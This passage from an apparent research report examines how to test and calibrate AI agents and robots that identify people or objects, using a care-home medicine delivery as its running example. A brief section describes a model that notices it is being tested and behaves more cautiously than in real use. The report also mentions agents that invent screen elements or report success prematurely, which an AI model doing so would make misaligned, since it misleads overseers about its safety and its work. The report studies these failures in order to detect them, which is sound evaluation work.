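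When Yang and colleagues hid all of the model's reasoning, its confidence went up. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the model still had the picture and the problem and may have judged the answer directly from them. The experiments also used small models and mathematics problems, so they don't show that a large model fails to account for its own uncertainty about a face.

Another proposed cause is training that rewards definite answers. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. This explains why a model might guess, but not why it would also report 90% confidence. Xuan and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for this explanation. Developers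 typically train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, yet o1, o3 and o4-mini were better calibrated than GPT-4.1, while another reasoning model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, was worse on most of the tests. A better test would compare two models trained identically except for the penalty for wrong answers.

Models may also rely on what they expect from language instead of what the picture shows. For example, a model might report steam above a mug because descriptions of hot drinks usually mention it. The evidence that this causes overconfidence is indirect. Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems as pictures and as text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 43.1 points with pictures and 20.0 with text. This shows that the model was worse calibrated with pictures, but not that its expectations from language were the cause, and o3 was slightly better calibrated with pictures.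 Researchers could test the idea directly by altering a picture to contradict the usual expectation and checking whether the model's answer and confidence change.

### Training models to be less sure

Du and colleagues tried to repair the problem they had found by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clear and noisy images. One part of the reward encouraged its confidence to differ between the two. The other part was

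$$(2R-1)\,C,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence therefore earns points when the model is right and loses them when it is wrong.

Du and colleagues' reward doesn't encourage a model to report accurate probabilities. If a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, its average reward is $0.2C$, which is highest when it reports complete confidence. Under the Brier score, the same model would get its best average score by reporting 60%. Du and colleagues' reward may still make a model more sensitive to a poor image, but a designer who needs a reliable percentage would have to recalibrate the model afterwards.

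The full system raised accuracy by 8.8% across four tests. It isn't clear how much of this came from better confidence estimates, because the system also used a second "expert" model to criticise the answers and vote on them.

Changing the prompt can also help. Ding and colleagues found that asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step on university-level questions raised the share of cases in which its confidence matched its accuracy from 49% to 68%. Threatening to punish the model for confident mistakes had almost no effect.

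### When the right answer is missing

Most of these tests can't show whether a model would answer "none of these" when the right option is missing. Wang and Rambow always included the object described, and Dang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions always included the right answer. An agent that scores 87.5% on such a test could still pick a wrong basket every time the right one is missing.

Sony and colleagues' face comparisons come closest, because the models could answer "uncertain". GPT-4o gave this answer for many true matches, particularly when the two photographs showed very different poses. That is sensible when the view is poor, but it made the model less useful. Gemini gave definite answers much more readily. It accepted 6.1% of the false matches and called only 2.7% uncertain, so it failed to reject 8.8% in total. These results don't show how well either model would notice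 that a person is missing from a whole gallery, which is harder than comparing a single pair.

Refusals can be mistaken for this kind of caution. Some developers train models not to name real people from their faces, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V in 2023. Such a model may refuse whether or not it recognises the person, so its refusals don't indicate how strong the evidence was. Counting them as "none of these" would overestimate the model's ability to notice that someone is missing, and counting them as errors would underestimate its ability to recognise faces. Asking whether two photographs show the same person avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require a name, and both GPT-4o and Gemini answered that question.

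### Reasons that the photographs don't support

A reviewer might ask an agent to explain an identification. Sony and colleagues found that even when GPT-4o and Gemini matched two faces correctly, their explanations often mentioned features that nobody could check in the photographs. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a face in profile with one seen from the front. Its explanation cited similar ears, eye shape and nose, but also included the caveat that the angle made some features hard to see.

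To measure how much such explanations were worth, the researchers first had GPT-4o explain 13,200 pairs after telling it which ones were matches. They converted the explanations into lists of numbers and modelled the two groups separately. For a new explanation $z$, they then calculated

$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{P(z\mid\text{same person})}{P(z\mid\text{different people})}.$$

An explanation with a ratio of 10 is ten times as typical of explanations for true matches as of those for false ones. Giving the models both scores and decisions from dedicated programs made the two kinds of explanation easier to tell apart. But the ratio measures only how an explanation is worded, so one that describes an ear the photograph doesn't show could still score highly. Sony and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't report how often the models invented features.

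Explanations could therefore make a review less reliable, because a reviewer who sees a correct match with convincing but invented reasons learns to trust the next explanation too. A reviewer who reads that two people have the same ears should first check that the ears are visible in both photographs.

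## How could an agent's identifications be tested the way witnesses are?

Most parts of a good witness experiment have a close counterpart in a test of an agent.

| Witness test | Agent test |
|---|---|
| Fillers who fit the description | Wrong people or objects that fit the instruction |
| Lineup without the culprit | Scene without the named target |
| Administrator who doesn't know the suspect | Prompt and staging that don't hint at the answer |
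| Confidence stated before anyone comments | Confidence logged before the agent acts or gets feedback |
| Viewing conditions | Distance, light and blur, which the tester can set |

Researchers have already removed the target in tests of robots, screen-operating software and models that answer questions about images. This report proposes combining all five parts in one test, as in the medicine delivery described below.

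Fillers don't work quite the same way in tests of agents. A witness who picks a filler puts nobody at risk, but a robot that gives medicine to a filler has made the mistake the test is meant to find. Testers should therefore count every wrong pick as an error, which is the stricter of the two measures used for witnesses.

### A lineup for a face recognition program

The closest published precedent is *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 237 people six videos of real crimes. After each video, participants saw a six-person photo lineup that contained either the culprit or an innocent person who resembled him. FaceNet, an older face recognition program, compared faces from the same videos with the lineup photos, and the researchers used its similarity scores in place of confidence ratings.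 FaceNet was better than the participants at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, whether or not the video was clear, and its highest-scoring matches were accurate.

The program had an easier task because it could use the culprit's picture for comparison, while the participants relied on memory. There were also only six culprits, and the analysis counted each video frame as a separate identification. Many frames of one man are weak evidence of how FaceNet would do with other men.

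### When the target isn't there

Some robots act as if an absent target were present. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot started from the same positions in the same kitchen with different instructions. With ordinary instructions, a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 completed the task in 92.5% of 200 runs. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, the robot never stayed still, and in 63.5% of runs it completed a task nobody had requested. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that a simulated robot had been told to pick up. The robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air.

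A robot that has to search faces a harder problem, because one view of a room can't prove that an object is missing. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) uses pairs of instructions for simulated buildings. One instruction names an object that is in a certain room, and the other names a plausible object that isn't. The best system reached the right room and correctly reported "found" or "not found" in 41.4% of runs. It reached the room in 62.6% of runs, so once there it was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

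Su and colleagues also checked why another version of their system wrongly reported objects missing. In 56% of these cases, the system had never reached the room. A tester who saw only the final answers could have mistaken a navigation problem for excessive caution.

Questions about a scene give similar results. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,636 questions that a household robot could answer with 1,636 that it should decline. The table shows how often people and some of the models declined when they should have.

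| | Object isn't there | Several objects fit | All five kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.2% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7% | 4.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 5.9% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

One question from the first column is "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?", asked about a scene with no teddy bear. The second column matters just as much for identification, because a robot told to check "the white cabinet" in a room with two white cabinets should ask which one. All these models are at least a year old, so current ones may do much better.

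On screens, the missing target is a button or field. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) changed a detail in correct descriptions of screen elements, such as the text or position, so that nothing on the screen matched. Of 18 models built specifically for operating screens, 13 scored zero for declining these requests. The test accepted a refusal only in a prescribed form, so formatting may explain some of the zeros. One of the 13, Holo1.5-72B, found 85% of the elements in the basic tasks, where the target was always present. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents faced with impossible tasks often invent screen elements, fill in the wrong fields or report success too early, when they could have told the user about the problem.

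More recent agents do respond when something is plainly unavailable. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, on a simulated phone. In 13 tasks, the option the user normally preferred was unavailable. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as they did on average, although that average was low, at no more than about one question for every three tasks.

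### Two rules for building absent-target tests

A test with only absent targets would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. In *VenusBench-GD*, GPT-4o correctly declined 43% of the impossible requests but found fewer than 7% of the elements in the basic tasks, so its refusals are weak evidence that it checked the screen. MM-UPD, a set of visual questions described in *Dr. No* (2026), solves this problem by pairing each question with a version that has no right answer. Its "dual accuracy" measure credits a model only if it answers the first and declines the second.

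The missing target also has to be plausible. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that all 16 models tested detected impossible wording, such as a question about the weight of a colour, more readily than missing visual evidence, typically by a factor of about four. A robot that rejects an impossible request may still bring the wrong mug when the right one is missing.

### A robot that delivers medicine

Suppose a robot in a care home receives a box of tablets and the instruction "Give this to Maria Keller. If you can't find her, bring it back." It has her photograph on file. Testers want to know how often it would give the box to someone else, and whether it would be less confident when it did.

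Researchers could begin with recorded video, which is cheap and can't harm anyone. They would film a large pool of volunteers one at a time, in the same room and wearing similar clothes, from 2 and 8 metres away. Then 250 of these people would take turns as the named resident. A collection of this size is feasible, since Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) assembled crime videos and mugshots of 231 people for witness research in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*.

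For each target, a dedicated face recognition program ranks everyone else in the pool by similarity, and the top-ranked person is the lookalike. The fillers should be less similar but still plausible. Argueta and colleagues took the 21st to 25th most similar faces from a gallery of 5,000, a rule this test could copy. *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces* suggests generating fillers directly from a description, which would make a large pool easier to build. But generated faces may contain flaws that a model could use to rule them out, so real faces are safer here.

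The robot's model then sees six people at a time, in one of three casts:

- the target and five fillers
- the lookalike and the same five fillers
- a sixth filler and the same five fillers

Comparing the last two casts shows how much a close resemblance hurts accuracy when the target is absent. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a related design for objects, keeping each scene fixed and changing only which of its six objects the instruction names. Testers could do the same with six similar medicine boxes to check whether the robot picks up the right one.

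Each cast appears at both distances, with the video either clear or blurred. Testers can add the blur afterwards. Bhatta and colleagues did this with their photographs, and also simulated air turbulence and tested faces in sunglasses. With three casts, two distances and two levels of blur, each target appears in 12 tests, and there are 3,000 tests in total.

Blocked views would be the next condition to add. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) sorted visual questions that lacked the evidence for an answer. In 52% of them the relevant part of the picture was too small or unclear, in 44% something blocked it, and in fewer than 10% the thing was absent altogether. (Some questions had more than one problem.)

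The instruction, the order of the clips and the names of the video files should give no hint of whether Maria is there, since a model might learn that "scene_B" never contains the target. In a separate run, testers could say "Maria is in the lounge. Take this to her." Real staff will often give instructions like that, and they will sometimes be wrong about where she is. If false deliveries rise when the wording implies that she is present, the robot is open to suggestion in the same way as a witness who assumes the culprit must be in the lineup.

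The model gives its choice and its confidence in a single reply, because asking about confidence afterward can inflate it. The software saves the reply before the robot moves. Zollo and Zemel also relied mainly on confidence from before the first action, when there is still time to prevent a mistake. Testers give no feedback and clear the model's memory after each test so that one answer can't influence the next.

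If the model starts each test with no memory, it can't learn how often Maria is present, so testers can run one set of tests and calculate its accuracy for any frequency, as with the witnesses' lineups. A robot that remembers earlier deliveries might check less carefully when the person is nearly always there, so testers would have to run separate tests with the person present at several different frequencies.

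A smaller live test with harmless boxes should follow, because video can't show whether the robot would walk closer for a better look, ask for a name, or hand the box to the person in the next chair.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Many tests give every failure the same score. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), for example, scored a simulated robot as failing whether it stopped at the wrong object or ran out of time. In a care home, the wrong object could be another resident's medicine, while running out of time only delays a dose. The live test should record the answer and the action separately.

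| Robot's answer | Robot's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right person | Gives her the box | Correct delivery |
| Right person | Gives it to her neighbour | Wrong action |
| Wrong person | Asks for a name, then stops | Wrong answer, no wrong action |
| Wrong person | Gives that person the box | Wrong answer and wrong action |
| "Not here", but she is | Brings the box back | Wrong answer, delayed dose |
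| "Not here", and she isn't | Brings the box back | Correct |

In practice, scoring an agent's answers can give different results from scoring its actions. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined clicks that were scored as wrong in a screen test because they fell outside the expected box. For the three strongest models, about a fifth of these clicks still had the right effect, sometimes because the model had clicked another button with the same function. Ning and colleagues found the opposite problem with Claude Opus 5, which carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. A tester who checked only whether the robot had handed over a box would miss the same kind of error.

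### Plotting confidence against accuracy

Testers then plot a separate curve for each condition, with the robot's confidence along the bottom and the share of correct identifications up the side. A perfectly calibrated robot's curve would follow the diagonal. The next table gives invented results for 500 identifications in each of two conditions.

| Confidence before acting | Near and clear | Far and blurred |
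|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 97% of 300 right | 60% of 210 right |
| 80–94% | 88% of 120 right | 50% of 160 right |
| Below 80% | 60% of 80 right | 40% of 130 right |

The robot is well calibrated near the person and badly overconfident far away. Combining the conditions would have shown that 82% of its most confident identifications were right, a figure that is accurate for neither condition. Under likelihood ratio theory, a witness with a poor view should make very few confident identifications, and most should still be right. This robot made 210 confident identifications in poor conditions, so it barely adjusted for how poorly it could see.

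### A small average error can hide a dangerous one

If a robot assigns 99% confidence to 5% of its judgments and only 80% of those are right, they add only about one percentage point ($0.05\times 0.19$) to its expected calibration error. But a care home that let the robot make deliveries only at 99% confidence would see 200 wrong deliveries per 1,000, instead of the 10 it expected.

Testers should therefore report the accuracy of the most confident judgments separately, along with how many there were. Catching a fault this large takes few trials. In 50 judgments, this robot would make about ten mistakes, while a robot that really was 99% accurate would make three or more less than 2% of the time.

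### Why rare errors need thousands of trials

Showing that confident errors are very rare is much harder. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need

$$(1-0.001)^n\le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000.$$

All 3,000 trials must be confident, correct judgments. One mistake raises the requirement to about 4,700. A robot that is highly confident in only 5% of tests would need 60,000 tests to produce 3,000 confident judgments.

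Published tests with absent targets are often far smaller. According to *MEGA-GUI* (2025), the screen test OSWorld-G has 510 possible tasks but only 54 impossible ones. An agent that handled all 54 correctly could still have a true error rate of about 5% on such tasks.

Repeated tests of the same people also count for less than they seem to. If each person appears in $m$ trials and the results for one person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

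$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even if the medicine robot were confident and right in all 3,000 of its tests, 12 tests per person and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure) would make them worth about 940. That would only show an error rate below roughly 1 in 310. The video test can reveal serious overconfidence and compare conditions, but it can't establish a rate of 1 in 1,000.

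Ordinary deliveries could supply the missing trials. The robot could follow the nurse for some months and log whom it would have given each box to and how sure it was, while the nurse handed over the boxes. This would produce thousands of realistic trials at little risk. However, the robot's answers would be scored against the nurse's choices, which would occasionally be wrong.

Errors in a test's labels can outnumber the errors of a good agent. *VenusBench-GD* reports mistakes in 2.6% of its own labels, the lowest rate among the six screen tests it compared. At that rate, 3,000 trials would contain about 78 wrong labels, while an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about three mistakes. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes a navigation agent that was told to find a television and stopped in front of one. The test scored this as a failure because that television was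 missing from the labels. Someone should review every confident error by hand, and a sample of the confident successes, since a wrong label can also make a mistake look correct.

### Asking more than once

Police learn little from a second lineup with the same suspect, because the witness may remember the first one. But testers can clear a model's memory between runs, so they can repeat each scene to measure how consistent its identifications are. They should still count all repetitions of a scene as one trial.

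Changing the wording or the image slightly between repeats might expose mistakes that the model would otherwise make every time, but the evidence is mixed. Zollo and Zemel averaged a simulated robot's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, which consistently reduced its calibration error. Ding and colleagues measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicted whether it was right about everyday photographs. Rewording the question made the prediction slightly worse for all three models. Adding faint noise to the picture improved it for one model and worsened it for the other two.

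### Copies make the same mistakes

When two witnesses to a crime agree, their agreement adds some evidence because they have separate memories of it. Robots that run the same model and see the same view add almost no independent evidence. If the model confuses Maria with her sister, every robot may confuse them in any care home the sisters visit. Adding robots therefore does little to increase the effective size of a test, and testers need to include more people and places instead.

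A different model may give a better second opinion. When Ding and colleagues included two other models' answers in the agreement score, its reliability rose from 57.0% to 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 64.6% to 67.4% for DeepSeek-VL2. For the third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it fell from 70.8% to 65.2%, perhaps because the other models made mistakes that LLaVA didn't. Before relying on a second model, testers should count how often both models confidently pick the same wrong person.

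### Training to the test

Developers can retrain a model or recalibrate its confidence after a bad result, which gives models an advantage over witnesses. But the model may learn to recognise the test instead of the problem. Jang and colleagues trained three versions of GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. In 1,800 runs with such instructions, none of them completed a task. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they completed other tasks in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as a version without this training. They had learned to recognise meaningless instructions but not to check whether the named object was present.

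Testers should reserve some people, rooms and kinds of missing target for the final measurement, without showing them to the developers. They need to repeat that measurement after every update, because the results for one version of the model may not hold for the next.

### Noticing the test

A model may detect signs of a test, such as six similar people filmed against the same wall, and become more cautious than it would be in real use. The results would then make it look safer than it is. Clearing its memory doesn't prevent this, because the clues are in the scene.

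Testers could hide occasional trials among ordinary deliveries, with a harmless box and a volunteer in the resident's usual chair. They could also compare how often the robot declines to deliver in these trials with how often it declines at work under similar conditions. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test, even if the robot made no mistakes in it.

### Deliberate deception

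A culprit can wear a disguise, but he can't test it thousands of times against the witness's memory. Someone with a copy of the robot's model can do nearly that, by altering a picture slightly, checking the model's answer and trying again. Suppose one altered picture in 10,000 makes the model confidently misidentify someone as Maria. A test with 3,000 ordinary scenes will probably not include such a picture, but an attacker who tries 100,000 altered pictures can expect to find about ten.

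An error rate from ordinary scenes therefore doesn't show how the agent performs when someone tries to fool it to get the tablets. The design needs a separate trial in which people practice on a copy of the model, then try to obtain the box using printed photographs, masks or patterned clothing. Testers should report the most successful method and the effort it took, and leave these attempts out of the ordinary error rate.

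## How sure must an agent be before it acts?

An agent whose identifications are right 95% of the time may be good enough to sort brackets but not to hand out medicine. The confidence it needs depends on the benefit of a right action and the harm from a wrong one.

### The break-even point

Let $B$ be the gain from acting on the right target, $C$ the loss from acting on the wrong one, and $p$ the probability that the identification is right. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worthwhile on average when

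$$pB-(1-p)C>0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, as giving someone another resident's heart tablets might, the agent should act only if it is more than 99% sure, because one mistake cancels out 99 successes.

The $p$ in this formula is the real chance of being right, which may differ from the number the agent reports. Suppose the agent acts whenever it reports 99% confidence, but only 90% of those identifications are right. With $C=99B$, its average result per action is

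$$0.90B-0.10\times 99B=-9B.$$

This overconfident agent loses $9B$ per action, whereas an agent that never made a mistake would gain $B$.

Estimates of $B$ and $C$ will be rough. If $C$, the harm from a mistake, is really half or double the estimate, the bar moves from 99% to about 98% or 99.5%, which doubles or halves the number of mistakes the agent may make. $B$ should include any harm that acting prevents, such as a missed dose. $C$ should include the harm to the person misidentified, who often bears most of it. A designer who counts only the owner's losses will set the bar too low.

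### Asking first, or taking a smaller step

Agents usually have more choices than acting or doing nothing. Suppose an agent can ask someone about its candidate at a cost of $A$, and always gets a truthful yes or no. Asking is then worth $pB-A$ on average, since the agent acts only after a "yes". Comparing this with the other two choices gives

$$\text{act without asking if } p>1-\frac{A}{C}, \qquad \text{ask rather than give up if } p>\frac{A}{B}.$$

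When $C=99B$ and asking a question reduces the value of the outcome by a tenth of $B$, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is between 10% and 99.9%. Being able to ask raises the confidence it needs to act without asking from 99% to 99.9%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, used payoffs of this kind for a robot that picks named objects out of clutter. The robot earned 5 points for a right grasp, lost 5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for each question. By the formulas above, it should ask when it is between 40% and 60% sure, though the real robot's cut-offs would differ because it planned up to three steps ahead and could also ask open questions. A 5-point penalty makes a wrong grasp a minor nuisance, but one of the paper's examples is a robot that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray. If the robot lost 495 points for a wrong grasp,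 it should ask unless it was 99.6% sure.

An agent can also take a step that is easy to undo, which makes $C$ small. A care robot could approach a resident and say a name before handing over any medication. If approaching the wrong person does a tenth as much harm as approaching the right one does good, the robot needs to be only 9% sure before it takes that step. An alert like the cancelled one in Baltimore County would likewise have two thresholds, a low one for showing a reviewer the picture and a much higher one for calling the police.

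Looking again is another step that takes little effort. *CommCP* (2026) describes robots that explore a building to answer multiple-choice questions about it. A robot multiplies its confidence in each answer by its confidence that the current view contains the information it needs. If it is 95% sure of an answer but only 40% sure that the view contains that information, the product is 38%, and the robot keeps exploring.

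### What a robot's movements reveal

All of these rules need a trustworthy probability. Models that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements don't normally report one, so Zollo and Zemel calculated it from the models' action tokens. OpenVLA, one of the four models they tested, describes each movement with seven tokens, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. For each token it assigns a probability to every possible value and picks the likeliest. The confidence is the average of the seven winning probabilities:

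$$c=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k p_k^{(d)}.$$

If the six arm tokens each have a probability of 0.80 and the gripper token has 0.99, the confidence is 83%.

The model's confidence score expresses how sure it is of its next movement. Zollo and Zemel tested whether the score also predicts success at the whole task, using 500 simulated runs for each set of tasks. OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 6.0 points on a set where it succeeded 88% of the time, but 38.1 points on a harder set where it succeeded 53% of the time. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of runs on one set and still had an ECE of 16.2 points, nearly all of which must have been underconfidence. A robot that asked for help whenever its confidence was this low would often ask when it didn't need to.

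Calibration also changed during a task. With OpenVLA, it improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was usually widest around the middle. Near the end, a robot that has already knocked over the bottle can be very sure of its next movement even though the task has failed. A robot could therefore start moving, get a better view, and decide just before it touches anything whether to continue. But it doesn't know in advance how long a task will take, so it would need another way to tell when it is halfway.

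Zollo and Zemel illustrated this with a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule was to stop the robot if it was close to an object and its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one run, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, it would have stopped a robot that went on to succeed. They offer these runs as examples, not as a test of the rule.

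The averaging used 20 rewordings of each instruction, written by another model, but the robot carried out the original instruction. The table shows the ECE, in points, before the robot's first movement.

| Model and tasks | Original wording | Average of 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| NORA, Spatial | 9.9 | 9.2 |
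| UniVLA, Spatial | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 11.3 | 11.4 |

The gain was large for OpenVLA and negligible for the others. Even OpenVLA's Brier score, which also depends on how well confidence separates successes from failures, barely improved (from 0.150 to 0.145 on the first set). Rewording mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and did little to identify which runs would fail.

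A more basic problem for identification is that a model can have high confidence in how to move its arm towards the wrong bottle. Confidence in a movement therefore can't be used as a measure of confidence that the object is the right one.

### Judging a model by its record

Zhang and colleagues estimate that second kind of confidence from past cases with known answers rather than from the model's stated confidence. When the model picks an object, their program finds the cases most similar in wording and appearance and works out how reliable the model was in them. Roughly, if the model was right in six out of ten close matches, its choice gets a confidence of about 60%. The program also distinguishes a poor record from a lack of similar cases, which is a sign that the robot has met something new.

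A test on a real robot compared the new system with GPT-5.1, using instructions such as "pick all medical objects". Each method handled 70 objects in ten scenes. GPT-5.1, which could also ask questions, matched the instruction to the wrong object 26 times, or 28 times when it used the new system's perception software. The three versions of the new system made 2, 8 and 9 such errors. The comparison suggests that GPT-5.1's main fault was acting too soon, though ten scenes is a small sample and the researchers assumed that the person answering the questions was reliable.

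In a separate test on recorded images, the researchers used a model's stated confidence to decide which objects to ask about. This was hardly better than choosing them at random.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to let the agent list several candidates and act on its own only when the list has been narrowed to one. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many candidates to keep so that the list includes the right answer in a chosen share of cases.

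Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether the person at a counter is Ana, Bea, Cleo or none of them. Its designers want its shortlist to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. They run the model on 19 past deliveries with known answers and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

For $N$ past cases and an allowed miss rate of $\epsilon$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position

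$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

when they sort the scores from lowest to highest. (The brackets mean "round up".) Here that is $20\times 0.9=18$, so the cut-off is the 18th of the 19 scores. Suppose it is 0.85. The shortlist for a new delivery then includes every answer with a probability of at least $1-0.85$, or 15%.

| Ana | Bea | Cleo | None of these | Shortlist | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
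| 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | Ana | Delivers |
| 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | Ana, Bea | Asks which one |
| 8% | 5% | 5% | 82% | None of these | Takes the parcel back |

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new delivery comes from the same mix of situations as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance that it is no higher than the 18th-lowest old score is at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident model gives low probabilities to many right answers, which raises the cut-off and makes the shortlists longer.

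A 90% guarantee covers all of the robot's deliveries taken together, so the robot may be right less than 90% of the time when it delivers without asking. Suppose that out of 1,000 deliveries, the robot has a single name on its shortlist in 500 and asks about the other 500. The right name may be missing from 100 shortlists, and all 100 could be among the deliveries it made without asking. Then 20% of its unaided deliveries would go to the wrong person. The break-even formula uses the agent's accuracy in the cases where it acts, so testers still have to measure that separately.

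Stronger guarantees also require more data. Guaranteeing that a shortlist includes the right answer 99% of the time requires at least 99 past cases, and 99.9% requires at least 999. With fewer cases, the shortlist must include everybody to meet the guarantee.

The guarantee fails if the setting changes. Suppose the designers collected their 19 cases by day and the robot now works at night. If the model gives the right person less than 15% in three out of ten night deliveries, the shortlist will leave her out that often, and no one will be able to tell from the calculation. The guarantee could also fail after a change of camera, the arrival of new residents or an update to the model. A rise in the share of visitors who aren't on file could have the same effect, unless the past cases included enough of them.

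### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, a system from 2023, applied this method to robots that plan with language models. The model chose among several written plans, and the robot asked a person when more than one stayed on the shortlist. As Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whichever plan it chose.

Their own system does not make that assumption. It generates ten possible movements, predicts how each would turn out, and describes the outcomes in words. A model then compares the descriptions with the instruction to produce a shortlist, with "none of the above" always among the options it considers. If one outcome is left on the shortlist, the robot goes ahead. If several options are left, it asks. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take the controls and show it what to do. The system learns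 from these corrections, which changes the robot's behaviour, so the researchers recalibrate the shortlist.

One instruction to the robot was "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". When all ten movements offered as options used the right-hand hole, a model asked directly tended to choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the user was left-handed. The researchers had the model first list the possible meanings and then judge the outcomes under each one. If the model considers left-handedness reasonably likely, some of the probability moves to "none of the above", and the robot is more likely to ask.

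The target was 85%, and calibration used 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous. With this way of questioning the model, the shortlists met the target in simulation and on a real robot arm. But each test used only 40 instructions, so a measured rate of 85% could be off by about 11 points either way.

A robot could meet any target by putting every option on the shortlist and always asking. Some alternatives that Yuan and colleagues tried came close to this. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it treated nearly every case as ambiguous, and in some tests the robot asked for clarification almost every time. Tests should therefore report how often a robot asks as well as how often the right answer is on its list. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce shorter lists, and reports fewer requests for help than earlier methods.

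### When a second look helps

If an agent isn't sure enough, it can check again. A second look helps less when it can fail in the same way as the first.

Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability that a man is its target. Its camera reports a match for 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. After one match, the probability is 90%. If errors are independent between looks, a second match raises it to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. But if the second and third looks are frames from the same second of video, they will nearly always repeat the first result, and the true probability stays close to 90%. A robot that treated the frames as independent would pass the 99% bar with almost no new information, then lose an average of about $9B$ each time it acted.

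Most second looks are in between. If the second look repeats 80% of the first look's false matches and 95% of its true ones, a second match multiplies the odds by only $0.95/0.80$, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 90% to 91%.

Zhang and colleagues found that treating repeated views as independent made their robot overconfident. They replaced the multiplication with a running average,

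$$p_{\text{updated}}=\omega\,p_{\text{old}}+(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{new}},$$

where $\omega$ sets how much weight the older views keep. Two views that each give 90% then leave the robot at 90%. This is safe, but it also throws away some of the benefit when a new view really does add something.

Asking the same model again is in principle the weakest check, though it can still help if the picture changes slightly each time. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of estimating confidence in the answers of Molmo, a model that points at objects. One ran Molmo on five slightly altered copies of each picture, and the other used Molmo's record on similar cases. The scores below measure how well the confidence estimates rank right objects above wrong ones, with a maximum of 100.

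| Source of confidence | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo's answer alone | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| Five altered copies | 82.5 | 59.7 |
| Record on similar cases | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| Both | 88.3 | 70.4 |

The combination probably did best because a record of similar cases can reveal a mistake that the model repeats on every altered copy.

Viewing an object from another angle can remove glare or show a part that was hidden. One version of Zhang and colleagues' robot picks up an object when its identification is uncertain and holds it in front of the camera, though they used this version only for a demonstration. A new angle won't help if the model confuses two sisters from every side.

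A check that uses a different sensor should be the strongest. A visiting sister who looks like a resident could confuse a face match, but she doesn't make the barcode on the resident's wristband harder to read. The barcode can still be wrong, for example if someone has swapped two wristbands, but a face match is unlikely to fail in the same cases. No published experiment seems to have compared all three kinds of check on the same robot, so this ranking is based on the reasoning about shared errors.

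### People who have seen the machine's answer

A person the agent asks is also a second sensor and can be wrong, but the formula for deciding when to ask assumed that people always answer correctly. Seeing the agent's answer first also makes a person's errors less independent of the agent's.

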